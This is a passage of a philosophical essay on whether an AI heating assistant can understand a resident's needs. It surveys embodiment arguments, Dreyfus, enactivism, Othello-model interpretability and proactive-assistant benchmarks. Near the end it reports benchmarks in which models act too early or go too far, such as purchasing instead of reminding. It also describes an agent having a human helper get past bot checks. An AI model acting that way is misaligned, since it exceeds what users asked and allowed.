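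One reason to think the loop matters is that people seem to build their concepts from it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, cites George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that even abstract concepts come from bodily experience, through metaphor. On this view, someone who calls a reply "cold" is drawing on what cold feels like. But a language model can also use the word in this sense, so using it correctly doesn't show that the speaker has ever felt cold.

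The heating assistant also has a small feedback loop. When it turns on the heating, the thermometer reading rises, and it can use the new reading to decide when to stop. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that such interaction is essential to intelligence but a body isn't. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space, which symbol grounding in their sense doesn't require. They define intelligence as having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. Data alone can be enough for prediction, but the other abilities require outside feedback so that the agent can tell better states from worse ones and find out what its actions cause. A digital environment can provide this feedback, as it has for programs that became superhuman at chess and Go.

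Ma and Narayanan's main example is an agent on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code fixes or small programs online, compare what each kind of work brings in, and do more of whatever pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets past checks meant to keep out bots, but only on the agent's instructions. They see no point at which this agent would need a body.

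They argue that a disembodied system could in theory acquire physical intuition, since programs have learned something about gravity from visual data, but they concede that a body may be the only practical way to get it. They reply that an agent can be intelligent without physical intuition. That may be true of an agent running an online business, but a heating assistant has to deal with wet coats and draughts.

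Severe paralysis counts more directly against the claim about sensorimotor skill. After a stroke in 1995, the French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could control little more than his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking. He still understood what it is to be cold. Defenders of the claim can reply that Bauby had moved about for four decades before his stroke, but this reply drops the requirement of present skill and relies on his history.

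### The windows in Dreyfus's classroom

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that AI researchers had misunderstood everyday skill. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) begins with the problem of relevance. Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a program to have common sense once it contained a few million facts. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter in a given situation. If the forecast changes, the assistant should reconsider when to start the heating, but not the resident's name or the length of a wash cycle. A program that checked every stored fact for relevance would take far too long. One version of this difficulty, the frame problem, is how a program can know which of its other beliefs to leave alone when something changes.

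Minsky proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that a program would need another frame to recognise which frame applied, then another to recognise that one, and so on without end.

Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argues that skilled people don't face this problem. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners, but if the room gets too warm, the windows "solicit" her to open them. She doesn't consult a list of facts about windows. Her earlier attempts to make the room comfortable have changed how it looks to her, so that she notices what has mattered before. She also takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them. (The heating assistant's situation is odd in this respect, because its written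 commands do turn on the heating.)

Dreyfus finds a possible mechanism in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out food, connections in its olfactory bulb strengthen according to how well the food satisfies its need. When it later meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Freeman found that these patterns reflect what a smell means to the animal more than the smell itself. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all its other patterns shift a little. Freeman contrasts this with computer memory, where adding a new item leaves the old ones unchanged.

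The contrast holds for the assistant's saved notes, since a note that the resident dislikes draughts doesn't alter the note about her Tuesday walk. But training the language model adjusts weights throughout the network, so in this respect a trained model resembles Freeman's rabbit more than Minsky's program.

Language models have also weakened the argument from relevance. Barandiaran and Almendros report that models have passed tests of common sense designed to be especially hard for them. In an earlier chapter, *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus found it ironic that computers were good at logic but poor at pattern recognition and language, and suggested that detached reasoning might depend on involved, bodily forms of intelligence. Since then, computers have become very good at language without first acquiring bodily skills. Dreyfus's regress still counts against programs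 that choose among stored frames by explicit rules, but it doesn't show that a computer can't pick out what is relevant.

A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models acquired their sense of relevance second-hand. People who had been too warm wrote about opening windows, and training captured the pattern. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise describe a model's output as "purpose-structured" because the model learned from texts that express people's purposes. An infant, by contrast, acquires language by interacting with a community and with the world they share, as Murray Shanahan points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Lin adds that current models lack persistent online learning, so ordinary use doesn't keep changing them the way experience changes a child.

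These are real differences in how the skill arose, but it is less clear that they prevent understanding. Someone who had learned about frostbite only from explorers' diaries might know very well what to do about it. She has been cold before, though, and Dreyfus ends by appealing to this kind of fact. He argues that even a perfect model of the brain would not find the right things significant unless the program also included a body much like ours, with our "needs, desires, pleasures, pains". For example, an open window is inviting only to someone who can be too warm. Dreyfus thought nobody had a chance of building such a model.

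### Systems that maintain themselves

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach to the mind in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Ezequiel Di Paolo and others have since developed it. Enactivists trace significance to life itself. A living thing has to keep producing and repairing itself, so some things in its surroundings are good for it and others are bad. It tells these apart and acts accordingly, which enactivists call "sense-making".

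Barandiaran and Almendros turn this idea into three conditions for being an agent, which they illustrate with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium meets the condition of individuality because its metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. It meets the condition of normativity because this way of existing sets standards for what is good or bad for it. Sugar keeps the process going, and poison damages it. The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires an agent to be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings, and the bacterium meets it by swimming up the sugar gradient. A hospital patient whose nurse moves him has not acted in this sense, even if the move was good for him.

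Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model clearly fails their first two conditions. People and machines maintain it from outside, and the hardware persists whichever calculation it performs, or if it performs none. Engineers chose the formula that defines success during training. A model can often find mistakes in its own answer when asked, but Barandiaran and Almendros say that it doesn't notice them otherwise. That is too strong for newer systems, which often check their work unprompted, though engineers trained them to do so.

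The remaining condition is a matter of degree. A bare model only responds to prompts, but software that lets it plan, use tools and add to its own input makes it more of a source of what happens. The heating assistant acts at four without a request from the resident, so it looks more like an agent than a chatbot does, although a timer or a calendar update in the software probably triggered it.

Barandiaran and Almendros extend agency beyond metabolism. People also maintain themselves as bundles of habits and projects. A philosopher who struggles over a paragraph is trying to go on being a philosopher, and her standards come from that identity, even though the paragraph won't help her survive. This makes the theory more plausible for people, but it also leaves open the possibility of machine agency. If a network of habits can sustain itself and set its own standards, a machine might have one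 without being biologically alive.

### Haugeland on giving a damn

John Haugeland put the objection bluntly in *Understanding natural language* (1979): "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) sets out the argument and applies it to language models.

Haugeland begins by noting that we can make sense of a remark only as part of something larger. A chess move is legal or sensible only in light of the earlier moves. In ordinary conversation, almost any common knowledge may matter, and so may the particular situation. Haugeland adds that understanding also depends on the listener's own life. Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* illustrate this with shame, guilt and embarrassment. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what it is to feel diminished. Even translating an account of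 an embarrassing incident well requires seeing that it was embarrassing.

Suppose the resident tells the assistant, "My mother-in-law kept her coat on all through dinner." The assistant may correctly infer that the house was cold, that the resident was embarrassed, and that it should start the heating earlier next time. It might also write a tactful reply. Haugeland would still deny that it understood the remark, because it has no standing of its own that a bad dinner could damage.

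The programs Haugeland knew could not have made these inferences. Lemelin argues that Haugeland's point applies even more strongly to models that can, because they show how much a system can do without caring. He rejects what he calls additive views, on which understanding arises once engineers add enough parameters, training examples or modules. On his reading, caring and taking responsibility are conditions for understanding anything at all, so engineers can't add them to a finished machine.

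This sets a higher standard than enactivism does. A bacterium makes sense of sugar, but it doesn't take responsibility for anything. It also isn't obvious that every kind of understanding requires responsibility. A two-year-old who cries because she is cold seems to understand something about being cold.

### The stakes argument, premise by premise

We can combine these ideas into an argument about the heating assistant:

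1. To understand a need, one must grasp why it matters to whoever has it.
2. Only something to which things matter can grasp why anything matters.
3. Things matter only to a system that has to maintain itself and can fail to do so.
4. The heating assistant is not such a system.
5. Therefore, the heating assistant does not understand the resident's need.

The argument is valid if "grasp why it matters" means the same thing in the first two premises. The phrase could mean knowing what the need involves. The assistant may know that cold makes the resident's fingers ache, that damp clothes make it worse, and that she would rather pay for an extra hour of heating than shiver. On this reading, the first premise is plausible but the second is not, because a system could learn these facts without having needs. A botanist can understand a seedling's need for nitrogen without supposing that the seedling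 feels anything.

Alternatively, grasping why a need matters could mean being moved by it. Then the second premise is close to a truism, but the first looks false. A callous landlord may fully understand that his tenants are freezing without being moved. Haugeland's defenders could say that the landlord understands because other things matter to him, including his own comfort. On this third reading, grasping why the tenants' need matters requires recognising it as the same sort of thing as one's own needs.

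But people often understand needs they have never had. A midwife who has never given birth can understand what a woman in labour needs, sometimes better than another mother would. Defenders reply that the midwife has been in pain, frightened and tired, and can work from there, whereas the assistant has never been cold or felt anything else it could work from. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how similar the experiences have to be. Things can go badly for a bacterium too, and that gives it no insight into labour or cold walks. Most of the midwife's advantage over the bacterium comes from her knowledge and her ability to reason, and a machine might have some of both.

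Defenders therefore have to explain what having something at stake adds to such knowledge. One answer is that it helps in cases nobody has described. If the resident comes home from a funeral and sits in the garden in her coat, a friend may sense that she doesn't want anyone to fuss over the temperature. If the assistant could get such cases right only by having needs of its own, its mistakes would eventually reveal that it lacked them. If it could get them all right without such needs, having something at stake would add nothing to what it can do, and the argument would become one about consciousness, because it would depend on a feeling that the assistant lacks.

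Ma and Narayanan reject the third premise, describing survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". They argue that living things became intelligent because staying alive in a changing world is hard, and that a sufficiently complex digital task could have the same effect. Enactivists can answer that a developer could change the assistant's goal from keeping her warm to keeping the bill down, and it would pursue the new goal just as readily. Nobody can give a bacterium the goal of avoiding sugar and leave the rest of its life as it was. A goal that someone assigns does differ in this way from one that comes from how a system exists. But it doesn't follow that only the second kind can make things matter, and people do take up new goals at other people's suggestion.

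Ma and Narayanan's position is also compatible with the argument's conclusion. They count feelings and the ability to set one's own goals as human traits rather than parts of intelligence, and say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent. Haugeland could agree that such an algorithm is intelligent while denying that it understands.

The fourth premise is the most likely to be true. The assistant does nothing to keep its server running, and a cold evening doesn't harm it. An error in its state for cold isn't bad for it in the way a failing heart is bad for the animal.

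### Robots and artificial metabolisms

Engineers have adapted the technology behind language models to control robots, with networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Suppose the heating assistant had a robot body controlled this way. It could meet the resident at the door, notice that she was shivering, bring a blanket and check whether the shivering stopped. Its movements would change what it sensed, which largely meets the demand for sensorimotor skill. If it kept learning from these encounters, it would also build up its own history of coping and no longer depend entirely on other people's descriptions. Barandiaran and Almendros expect robotic bodies to significantly affect models' skills, but they considered it too early to judge the robots of the time.

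A body of this kind doesn't by itself give the robot anything to lose. Its designers could make it return to its charger when the battery runs low, and it would then be acting to keep itself running. Enactivists would answer that the robot's parts don't depend on this activity. Its owner could leave it in a cupboard for a year, charge it and find it much as it was, whereas a bacterium that can't feed eventually falls apart. A robot that had to repair its joints and replace its worn parts would come closer to the enactive conditions, but it is hard to say how close would be enough.

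Another proposal is to simulate the missing part. Searle's reasoning about simulated rain implies that a simulated metabolism would keep nothing alive. Dreyfus objected mainly on practical grounds, because he thought it hopeless to model a human body in enough detail. A more optimistic essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) suggests that engineers guided by Heidegger and Haugeland "might make computers give a damn". Lemelin's criticism of additive views would apply to any attempt to do this by adding one module, but would not obviously apply to a system designed around its own upkeep from the start.

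Even a system with something at stake might not understand the resident. Suppose the developer gives the assistant a store of energy that drains whenever the hall thermometer falls below 19 °C while the resident is at home, and the software deletes the assistant when the store is empty. The assistant's survival now depends on the temperature reading. But a candle under the thermometer would protect the assistant as well as a warm house would, even though the resident would still be cold.

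## What has been found inside language models

Researchers with access to a language model can read all its activations. They can also change an activation and let the calculation continue, which nobody can do in comparable detail with a human brain. This makes two of the disputes partly empirical: whether models have the inner organisation that functional accounts require, and how much a system can learn about the world from text.

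If a functional account is right, a model that understands a situation should contain a state that stands for that situation, and changing this state should change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. If the deflationary view is right and a model has only a long list of correlations among words, researchers should find no such state, and the model should do badly on inputs unlike its training text. Ma and Narayanan expect a mixture. They think a system can predict language well without grounding, but that a program can't generalise beyond its training unless it acts and gets feedback.

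Some people think text preserves much of the world's structure, so they expect a text-only model to recover how colours resemble one another or where cities are. Others expect gaps, especially for words most closely tied to seeing, touching or moving, because they think the meaning of words depends on having senses or a body. Searle's argument is compatible with either result, because he granted that the program in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker and put no limits on how it is organised internally.

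### Probes and interventions

To build a probe for the heating assistant, researchers would record its activations on thousands of afternoons, note whether the resident came home cold each time, and train a small separate program to predict this from the activations. They would then test the probe on new afternoons.

A successful probe may have computed the answer itself from traces of the calendar entry, since even a network with random weights preserves some of its input. Researchers can run the same probe on an untrained network and compare its accuracy, which helps separate what the trained network has learned from what the probe has computed. But the trained network might still compute something that has no effect on its behaviour.

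To find out, researchers have to intervene. They could leave the calendar entry as it is and change the assistant's activations until the probe indicates that the resident will be warm. If the assistant now leaves the heating off, the state was one of the causes of the command. If it turns the heating on anyway, the state made no difference on that occasion. A crude change might disrupt the assistant in some unrelated way, so researchers should predict exactly how its behaviour will change.

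### The Othello model

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so its legality can depend on discs on the far side of the board. The trapped discs then change colour.

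The model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C4", and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

To check whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested this version on games that did begin with C5, its preferred move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so the training games may have included some of the test positions. But the model received only moves, not board positions, and it had not been trained on these sequences. It had also never acted on anything,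 so within this one game the result counts against Ma and Narayanan's claim about generalising.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of the squares. A probe with one extra layer was wrong about only 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when the same kind of probe was trained on activations from the corresponding layer of an untrained network.

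The probe's extra layer raised the suspicion that the probe was computing part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed that suspicion by showing that the model represents squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes trained to make this distinction are right more than 99% of the time from the model's fourth layer on. A probe trained to tell black from white also has to take into account whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two.

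For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations x step by step until the probe reported a different disc there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers wanted, and α is the step size. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because the next layer partly undid it. They then compared the model's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong moves and omissions. In 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, the model made 0.12 errors on average, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68. Another 1,000 positions can't be reached in any legal game, so the model can't have memorised what follows from them, and there it made 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

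This is strong evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation. But Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that it shows a model can represent physical processes, because the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. A list of moves also determines the board completely, whereas the words "walk, back at five" don't determine how cold someone will be.

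### Many small rules

A model can represent the board correctly and still compute it in a messy way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes a rule the model appears to follow: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". The rule can be wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then correct the mistake. Other parts of the model detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Individual neurons in three of the eight layers detect about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons mainly respond to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner at the start. The researchers' best guess was that the model has only a collection of such rules, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single compact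 algorithm.

Later work suggests a mixture. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe each neuron by a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. They then switched off the neurons that detected a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what the descriptions suggest, but the model often worked without them, so it must have other mechanisms too.

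The Othello model has a shared state that the patched heating assistant lacks, though the two may seem alike. One set of the model's rules works out the board, and another uses the board to find legal moves, so changing the record of a single square affects all the later rules that depend on it. The developer's rules for taxis, mild afternoons and the sister's house each lead directly from an input to a command. Functional accounts don't require a tidy procedure for producing shared state.

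Readers of the interim report added that an ordinary Othello program also performs a long series of local checks. One noted that the obvious way to work out the board, applying up to 60 moves in order, takes more steps than an eight-layer network has. The collection of rules may be a reasonable solution for such a network.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that probes can tell legal from illegal moves in the original Othello model's activations. The probes can also tell whether an illegal move is on an occupied square, traps no discs or would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues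 left interventions to future work, so we don't yet know whether the model uses this information.

### From memorising to calculating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network that first memorised answers and later learned to calculate them. Its task was to add numbers that start again at 0 after 112, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 50 = 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other sums right too.

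To find out how, Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and looks for the answer that fits. For two numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113,

for five different values of k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. A single term would hardly be enough, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. But different values of k produce these near misses at different wrong answers, so only the correct one scores highly on all five.

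Removing the five frequencies (the values of w) reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The researchers also found that the mechanism for calculating answers developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised ones. The sudden improvement came as training, which penalised large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

Beckmann and Queloz describe this as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The network answered the sums it trained on correctly both before and after the change, so testing only those sums would not have revealed it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that some networks learn a different algorithm for the same task, so even correct answers to every sum don't show which algorithm a network uses.

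As with the leaking tank, the calculation doesn't determine what the symbols represent, since they could equally represent the seats on a large Ferris wheel.

### A city map with impossible streets

Good predictions and a successful probe can also give too favourable an impression of a model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them and trained models on the directions. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points, and a probe correctly identified the model's current intersection 91% of the time.

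Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model treated places consistently. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same sequences of turns from there, while routes that lead to different intersections should allow at least some different sequences. The researchers compared models trained on three kinds of route, including shortest routes varied to imitate traffic. In the last column, 100% means that the model identified every checked sequence that is possible from one place but not from another.

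| Routes in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, varied for traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips don't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

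The faults mattered when the models had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. For the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and to 6% when they replaced 10% of the turns. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, and still completed 97% of routes when random legal turns replaced half of its own. The Othello model trained on random games passed the same kinds of test, while a version trained on championship games failed them. Both results suggest that a model learns more about a world from varied examples than from expert ones.

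An assistant trained on ordinary Tuesdays may be in the same position as the model trained on shortest routes, and we can test it in a similar way. "Walk, back at five" and "up the hill till five" should lead to the same command at four, and to the same responses if the resident then takes a taxi, stays out until seven or reports that the boiler has failed. Counting correct commands would tell us much less, because the right thing to do may be nothing for most half-hours of the year, and an assistant that ignored all its inputs could get those right.

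### Larger models

Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about what could follow matched only 21% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so this figure is weak evidence about current systems, but it is worth testing whether they too can solve such puzzles without keeping track of the possibilities.

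Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic has since replaced, turned particular inputs into outputs. Before the model began a line of verse, it activated possible rhyming words for the end of that line. It also answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. The same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and only the final step depended on the language. Beckmann and Queloz would count such features as a sign of conceptual understanding.

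However, Singh and colleagues point out that such explanations are hard to check in large models. In Othello, researchers can compare what they find with the true board, but they have no list of correct answers for the features of a commercial model.

In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly answers the worry that a probe may find information the model doesn't use, because nobody has to train a separate classifier for each fact. That seems too generous, because if such a system reported that the heating assistant's activations contain "she will be cold", we would still need an intervention to find out whether that information affects the heating.

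### What text alone can supply

Networks can learn about things they never observe from the sequences those things produce. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues (2024) generated symbols from processes with hidden states and trained networks only on the symbols. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. The octopus would need to make the same inference about the islands, which are far more complex than these processes.

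Text also contains information about colour. Patel and Pavlick gave the text-only GPT-3 examples that paired names for reds with the red, green and blue values that computers use. GPT-3 could then match names to values for blues. Because it might have memorised such values from web pages, the researchers also rotated the whole colour space. This made memorised values useless but preserved the relations among colours, much as their rotated grids did for directions. A 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors text-only models assign to colour words partly matched human judgments of how similar the colours look. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes of Llama-2, another text-only model, could recover where places are and when events happened.

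These results suggest that text can teach a model something about the structure of what people see. But a model may place orange between red and yellow without being able to recognise an orange object, unless it also has a camera and has learned to connect the camera's images with colour words.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings measured qualities such as how emotionally arousing a word is, while others measured how far people experience the thing it names through each sense or act on it with different parts of the body. Models agreed with people most on the non-sensorimotor ratings, less on the sensory ratings and least on the movement ratings, which is the kind of gap that defenders of grounding expect. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on the vision-related ratings.

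The improvement from images suggests that at least part of the gap comes from missing information, which a developer can supply without giving the model a living body. But commercial models differ in many ways besides their use of images, so comparing them can't fully isolate the effect. The weak results for movement are more compatible with the view that acting teaches something that text rarely conveys. The heating assistant may have an excellent grasp of how "cold" relates to "miserable" and "January", but a poorer grasp of how numb fingers make it harder to unlock a door.

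Text and image models also organise things in similar ways. Ramidi and Scharp review experiments that matched words to pictures without any examples, and a study by Aho and colleagues that used a few. Aho's program was given the correct word-picture pairs for some concepts, then matched two new words to two new pictures by comparing how each related to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among objects, and found that the choices of a text model and of a model that also handles images both resembled people's.

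Matches with the brain can be much weaker. A study by He and colleagues compared language models with electrical recordings from people listening to stories, and found average correlations of only 0.057 and 0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match. Positive correlations this small show that the models and the brain have something in common, but give very little indication of how much.

### The board and the Chinese room

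If Searle's man worked from the weights of the Othello model instead of a Chinese rulebook, he wouldn't know that the symbols he hands out are moves. While he worked, researchers could change some of the numbers on his scratch paper, and his answer would then be a legal move on a board with one disc flipped to the other colour.

This finding helps defenders of the systems reply, who previously had to rely on the quality of the answers. They can now point to a part of the system that tracks the Othello board and affects what the system does. A functionalist may count that as strong evidence of understanding within the game. But Searle's premise was that handling symbols by their shape can't give them meaning, however well organised the process is. He could accept every measurement and reply that the numbers represent a board only to researchers who know how to play Othello.

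## Anticipating a need: habit, prediction and stable aims

The resident can't inspect her assistant's activations, so she has to judge it by what it does. One Tuesday it turned on the heating before she asked. To tell how much that shows about the assistant, she needs to see what it does when her circumstances change.

Suppose the developer builds three versions. The copying assistant repeats the schedule of past weeks. The correlating assistant has three winters of records, covering her calendar, messages, the forecasts and every change she made to the thermostat. It finds the past days most like today and does what she did then. The modelling assistant tracks where she is, how cold she feels, what she knows and what she wants, and works out what would help. On an ordinary Tuesday, all three turn on the heating at four.

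One Monday night she writes that she has a fever and won't be walking the next day. The correlating assistant finds that she rarely touched the thermostat on days without a walk, so it does nothing. She was usually at work on those days. The modelling assistant represents her as ill in bed. People often feel cold while a fever is rising and too warm later, so this assistant heats the bedroom in the morning and asks how she is.

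During the week at her sister's, her walk is still in the calendar because the entry repeats automatically. The correlating assistant has no record that she is away, and a calendar entry for a walk on a frosty day has always coincided with a warm house at five.

In the last case, the hall has a camera. The resident comes in shivering and says that she is warm enough. In the records, she usually turned the heating down after saying that. The modelling assistant has to explain both her words and her shivering. She might be worried about the bill, or the fever might be coming back. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) introduces *ProVoice-Bench*, a set of tests for voice assistants. The tests include a similar conflict, in which the assistant should interrupt when someone's words contradict her digital records.

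| New case | Copying assistant | Correlating assistant | Modelling assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a fever | Heats at four, after a cold morning | Leaves the heating off | Heats the bedroom early and asks how she feels |
| She is at her sister's | Heats the empty house | Heats the empty house until its records include such weeks | Leaves the heating off, then warms the house before she returns |
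| She says she is warm but is shivering | Keeps to the schedule | Turns the heating down | Leaves the heating as it is and asks |

One case is rarely enough to tell the assistants apart. The correlating assistant would pass the sister test if its records covered a winter with a few absences, and the modelling assistant would fail it if the software didn't load the calendar. There is also no sharp line between the two, because a network that learns from varied enough records may develop an inner model, as some of the networks in the previous section did. If the assistant runs on a language model, its records include much of what people have written about fevers and sisters, so few domestic situations are entirely new to it. A good test therefore has to change a familiar situation so that the usual response is wrong.

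### What the resident knows

To model the resident, the assistant has to track what she believes separately from what is true. Suppose she turns on the heating from her phone while she is on the hill, and ten minutes later the boiler fails. She falsely believes that she is coming home to a warm house. Psychologists call the ability to track such mental states theory of mind, and often test it in children with false-belief stories. In one, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. To pass the test, a child must say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard.

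*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes early false-belief tests of language models. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then showed in 2023 that small changes could easily upset such results. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but still attributed the false belief in altered versions like this one. It made the same mistake as the correlating assistant, giving the answer that fits similar stories in which the person is wrong.

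GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in text before they answer, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) concludes that this helps them withstand such alterations. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that simple changes to the format can still disrupt them. They also describe a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues trained probes on two small models reading false-belief stories. The probes could separately detect what the protagonist believed and what was true, so even small models can contain the information needed to distinguish the two.

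Van Duijn and colleagues add that a model can predict someone's state of mind correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. The assistant might say, when asked, that the resident expects a warm house, and still not tell her that the boiler has failed. For an assistant that is supposed to anticipate needs, acting on such predictions matters more than scoring well on false-belief stories.

### Assistants that act without a request

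Several groups have tested whether models can tell when to help. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and tested whether models could identify the moments when the user needed an AI system's help. Without extra training, six models caught between 81% and 97% of these moments, but only 51% to 61% of their offers were correct. The published accuracy figures imply that users needed help at about half of the test moments. An assistant that always offered help would have caught every need, and its offers would have been correct about half the time, only slightly less often than the models' offers. The figures also imply that the models offered help at 52% to 91% of the moments when users didn't need it.

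Training a small Llama model on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62%. A structured memory of each user's habits raised overall accuracy from 54% to 60%. But the correlating assistant could also improve in both ways, so better timing is weak evidence that a system models the person it is helping.

*PRISM* (2026) reports false-alarm rates above 50% for GPT-4o and other older models on a different test. Its own system, which sends only borderline cases to slower reasoning, reduced the rate to 23%. It also sets its threshold for acting according to the costs of mistakes, which affect how we should interpret false alarms. If B is the benefit of heating the house when the resident needs it, C is the cost of heating it needlessly and p is the probability that she needs it, the assistant should act when

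p > C / (B + C).

If coming home to a cold house is four times as bad as wasting an hour's heating, the threshold for acting is 0.2. An assistant that knows the exact probabilities could then be right to act each time, even if most of its actions turn out to be unnecessary. Frequent false alarms may therefore result from the level of risk the developer told it to accept, rather than from a poor grasp of her needs. The assistant can also avoid some false alarms by asking her first. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as a choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting.

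Newer models show a similar tendency to do too much, according to human judges. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in simulated personal situations. In one example, a calendar entry for a trip might justify a reminder to buy supplies but not a purchase. The annotators accepted 72.9% of the responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 69.8% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Of all the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too far. The two best models chose only to observe in about 30% of their responses. Qwen3.8-27B did so in fewer than 1%, and annotators never faulted it for failing to help, but they accepted only 55% of its responses. Only one annotator judged each response, so some verdicts may reflect personal taste.

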